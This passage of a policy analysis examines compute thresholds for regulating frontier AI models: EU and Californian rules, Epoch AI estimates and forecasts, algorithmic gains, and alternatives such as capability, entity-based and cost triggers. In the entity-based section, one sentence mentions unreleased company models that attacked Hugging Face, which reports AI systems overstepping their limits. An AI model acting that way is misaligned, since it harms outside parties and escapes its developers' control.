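The European result looks wrong for the two smaller models. Meta would have to evaluate Llama 3.1 405B for systemic risks and protect it against theft. DeepSeek would mostly have to provide documents for V3, although the model came out five months later and competed with some of the best American models. Llama's classification has also become less appropriate over time. A company that released an identical model at the end of 2026 would be far behind the frontier, but would still have to persuade the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

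Grok 4 is above all three numbers, which seems right for one of the best models of July 2025. Its training run was the largest known, but it was not clearly the most capable model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. The uncertainty range for Grok 4 reaches almost to 150, so the two may be close.

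### How many models pass each number

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025. It contains 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Of the 33, only Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 in May 2025.

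These counts treat a model and its later versions as one model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for example, is counted with V3 because the company built it by further training V3. A law might count them separately.

Six of the 33 models, including ones from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and Saudi Aramco, were no more than 20% above the European threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%, so an honest provider could have placed any of the six above or below the threshold.

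Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers would grow by projecting the total compute developers would use for training and dividing it among models of different sizes, based on how developers had divided it in the past. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, each with 90% confidence. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff in August 2026. Without more staff, it would have roughly three to nine models above 10^25 per person, although many of those models would be old or unavailable in Europe.

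A month later, Epoch AI published a similar forecast for notable models only, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important. Epoch expected about 30 of them to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. For the central forecast, Epoch assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

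Public data can't show whether these forecasts are right. Growth at that rate from Grok 4's level would have produced a run of about 2.3 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known that month. Either growth slowed or developers no longer publish enough to measure it.

### Missing figures for the newest models

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave capability scores for GPT-6 Astra (166), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162), but there appear to be no reliable public estimates of the compute used to train these closed models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) had already noted that the exact training compute of most frontier models is often a trade secret. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can check whether the most capable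 models of 2026 also used the most training compute.

Even the older estimates are rough. Epoch AI rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models above 10^25 operations. Its list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, a figure inferred from benchmark scores and below California's threshold. Another Epoch AI estimate for the same model, 3.8 × 10^26, is well above the threshold. In its wider database, Epoch AI warns that a "likely" estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and a "speculative" one by a factor of thirty.

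A regulator can get a better figure by asking the developer, which knows how many chips it used and for how long. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no government has an independent technical way to verify the answer. This matters more for a model with a declared figure of 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, than for one like Grok 4, which probably used five times the threshold.

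### Thresholds that move with the largest model

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

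Kumar and Manning also looked at a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A government could staff an office for that workload and expect the office to remain about the right size.

The estimates on Epoch AI's list show how such a rule would have worked. In 2024 the largest run on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the relative threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. That would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and narrowly missed DeepSeek-V3. In February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25, freeing competitors from their duties. Llama would have dropped out, as a regulator might want, but so would GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, would never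 have qualified.

A developer also can't know where a relative threshold lies if a competitor keeps the largest run secret. A regulator could solve this by collecting developers' compute figures privately and announcing a new threshold once a year. In practice that would be a regularly updated fixed threshold, which would be much easier to follow.

Updates may need to lower the threshold as well as raise it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same abilities with less compute. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers are harmless and the growing burden on smaller developers. The right direction depends on what the government wants to find. A rising threshold follows the largest models, where new dangers may appear first. Known dangers take less compute to reproduce over time, so the threshold has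 to fall to keep covering them. If a model that can break into a hospital's network takes 10^26 operations to train today and 10^25 in two years, the later model is just as dangerous to a hospital that hasn't improved its defences.

### Better algorithms

Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, largely because they measure different things. The low estimates measure the compute needed to reach a given prediction error in pre-training. The high ones measure the compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's benchmark scores, so they also include gains from better data, reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs.

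DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough check on the low end of this range. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as many 21 months later, which would be a threefold gain each year if the two models were equally capable. DeepSeek-V3 was competing with better models than the original GPT-4, so the real gain was probably larger.

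Even if the compute needed to match a given model falls only threefold a year, a developer could match a late-2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4 × 10^24 operations three years later, well below the European threshold.

In principle, a regulator could correct for this by using "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. Heim and Koessler think this measure would track risk better than a raw count but would be much harder to calculate. Estimates of yearly progress range from threefold to sixtyfold, so after one year the largest correction would be twenty times the smallest.

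### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve performance much more in the later stages, especially by using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth as much pre-training compute for the same performance, although the figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matches the performance that had previously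 required $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

If GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 operations, the same roughly tenfold saving would produce an equally capable model with about 4 × 10^25. California's threshold of 10^26 would then cover GPT-4.5 but not the newer model. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-5 was below the threshold. If it was, OpenAI would probably have kept its company-wide duties because it had already trained GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 would not have needed its own transparency report.

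This weakens one of the main attractions of compute for regulators. Caputo (2025) says scaling laws let officials roughly predict what a planned model will be able to do, and warns that regulation built on those predictions will suffer if pre-training stops driving progress. Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, because developers had been expanding reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon take up a large share of the compute budget, and further progress would again require more total compute. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. That may be true of GPT-6 Astra, but the prediction can't be checked because no compute figures have been published.

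### What belongs in the total

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI counted only the final training run when it estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If experiments are included, it thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, because the company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

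*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) favours a broad count that includes discarded branches of training, data curation and any teacher model whose outputs the developer used for distillation. It argues that narrower rules leave out substantial parts of development. A broad count gives a fuller picture of the developer's work, but it is harder to estimate in advance and may be less informative about the model. If two companies produce the same model, the one that ran more failed experiments will have a higher count, even though its model is no more dangerous.

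Counting the training of teacher models makes the largest difference to the total. Including all of the largest Llama 3.1 model's training in the smallest one's total would raise it from 7.2 × 10^23 operations to 3.9 × 10^25. The smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer, would then have the same European duties as one fifty times its size. Leaving the teacher out has the opposite problem, because it ignores what the small model learned from the larger one.

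### Compute spent on answering

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds also ignore inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Yet in UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview got better at hacking when it could use more tokens, and therefore more inference compute.

Adding inference to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's test. That is about 1/470,000 of its training compute, so the total would hardly change even if an attack succeeded only because of the extra tokens. The relevant quantity is how much computation an attacker can afford for a single attempt, and a regulator can account for it by testing the model with a realistic budget. That budget will have to rise over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity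 to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, considerably faster than the supply of computing power.

### The critics and the defence

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, made a detailed case against compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). It argued that compute does not determine capability and capability does not determine risk. Developers can improve a model with cleaner data, better architectures or fine-tuning. The harm a model does also depends on its safeguards and on how people use it. Doctors, by contrast, use a threshold for low birth weight because good evidence connects low weight to harm.

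Some of Cohere's examples are weaker than they look. One compares a 2012 Google system for recognizing cats, which used 16,000 processor cores, with a system a year later that did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips. But a graphics chip performs far more operations per second than a core, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute the second team saved. Another is that Cohere's own Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses more compute than a model of BLOOM's size trained on 600 billion.

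Dean Ball gave a better example in a 2024 Hyperdimensional article. The Japanese company Sakana AI had merged existing open models into new ones that scored higher than the originals, without training anything from scratch. The threshold would have to rely on the compute used to train the original models, which may come from several developers. Ball recommended that governments instead adapt existing law and develop technical standards and good practice for red-teaming.

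However, performance and compute were closely related in a test of models trained with similarly efficient methods. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, leaving out one at a time and predicting that model's compute from its scores. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10^23 model from a 10^25 model, but not to sort models near a threshold. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models because it suspected that they followed a different pattern.

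Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold only selects models for a closer look. Transformer suggested in 2024 that governments set a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected GPT-5 to need. Governments would test every model above it for dangerous abilities and raise the threshold if they found none. But GPT-5 turned out to need less compute than GPT-4.5. Depending on where governments had set the threshold, they might have tested GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

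This reply works well when the threshold catches a harmless model, because the developer only runs some unnecessary tests and the regulator can then lift any precautions, as Heim and Koessler recommend. It works less well when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because then nobody takes the closer look. Improvements in algorithms and reinforcement learning make such misses more likely over time, unless the regulator lowers the threshold or has another way to find these models.

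### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold would avoid both errors if testing cost nothing, but a regulator can't run a full set of tests on every model to find out which ones need testing.

Ordinary benchmarks, which developers usually run anyway, could provide a cheaper first check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of general benchmarks are at most a year behind the best. Under this definition, DeepSeek-V3 would have qualified on release, and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped out by the end of 2026. The definition moves with the frontier, like a relative compute threshold, but one company's wasteful training run wouldn't change it.

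General benchmarks can still miss the capabilities a regulator is looking for. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. Even among leading models, rankings vary by field. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index, but it trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Regulators also cannot use benchmarks to flag a training run that is still being planned.

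### Large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This would answer Ball's earlier objection that companies try to reduce their compute, because companies generally want to grow.

An entity-based trigger would have covered OpenAI whether GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 used more compute. It could also cover a company's experiments and unreleased models, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A company would know before training began that it had to comply.

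Deciding which developers are large is difficult. Spending on AI research is probably a better measure than revenue, which misses well-funded start-ups that sell little, but even spending may miss an efficient developer. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have cost only about $2.3 million. DeepSeek spent more than that in total, but an American or EU regulator would have trouble checking a private Chinese firm's accounts.

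An entity-based rule also doesn't specify which of a company's models to test. Google releases many, and most are small variants that need no special attention. Such a rule is therefore better suited to company-wide duties, such as protecting model weights or reporting incidents, than to pre-deployment testing.

### Training cost and number of users

Training cost closely follows compute and so has most of the same faults. In the example from Epoch AI, training cost falls from $202 million to $22 million with no loss of performance. The $100 million conditions in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover the expensive model but not the cheaper one. But cost may be fairly easy to measure. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost once from chip rental prices and once from the price of buying and powering the chips, and got $490 million both times.

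The number of users shows how many people a faulty model could affect, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with compute to find the most widely used models. But it is a poor measure of the risk of misuse, since a single user may be enough for a serious cyberattack. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to vetted partners because of its hacking abilities, so a threshold based on users would have missed the model that made the White House reconsider its approach. The number is also unknown before release, and no one can reliably count the users of a model whose weights are free to download.

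### Combining the measures

The effect of combining measures depends on whether a model has to meet all the conditions or only one. South Korea's law and most of the duties in California's SB 53 require all of them, so neither law can cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3.

A rule that applies when a model meets any one of several conditions can identify such models. It might cover any model above 10^26 operations, any model from a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, and any other model whose benchmark scores come close to the frontier. The compute condition would still give the regulator early notice of the largest training runs, and the spending condition would cover OpenAI even if its next model needed less compute than its last. The benchmark condition would cover DeepSeek-V3, but only once the model existed.

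A broad rule like this would catch many more harmless models, so the initial duty would have to be light, perhaps a notification and a set of standard test results. The EU can already use its designation power to cover a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but someone has to notice the model first. DeepSeek-V3 would have been easy to notice because the company published the model's results and weights. A model that its developer used only internally would be much harder to find.
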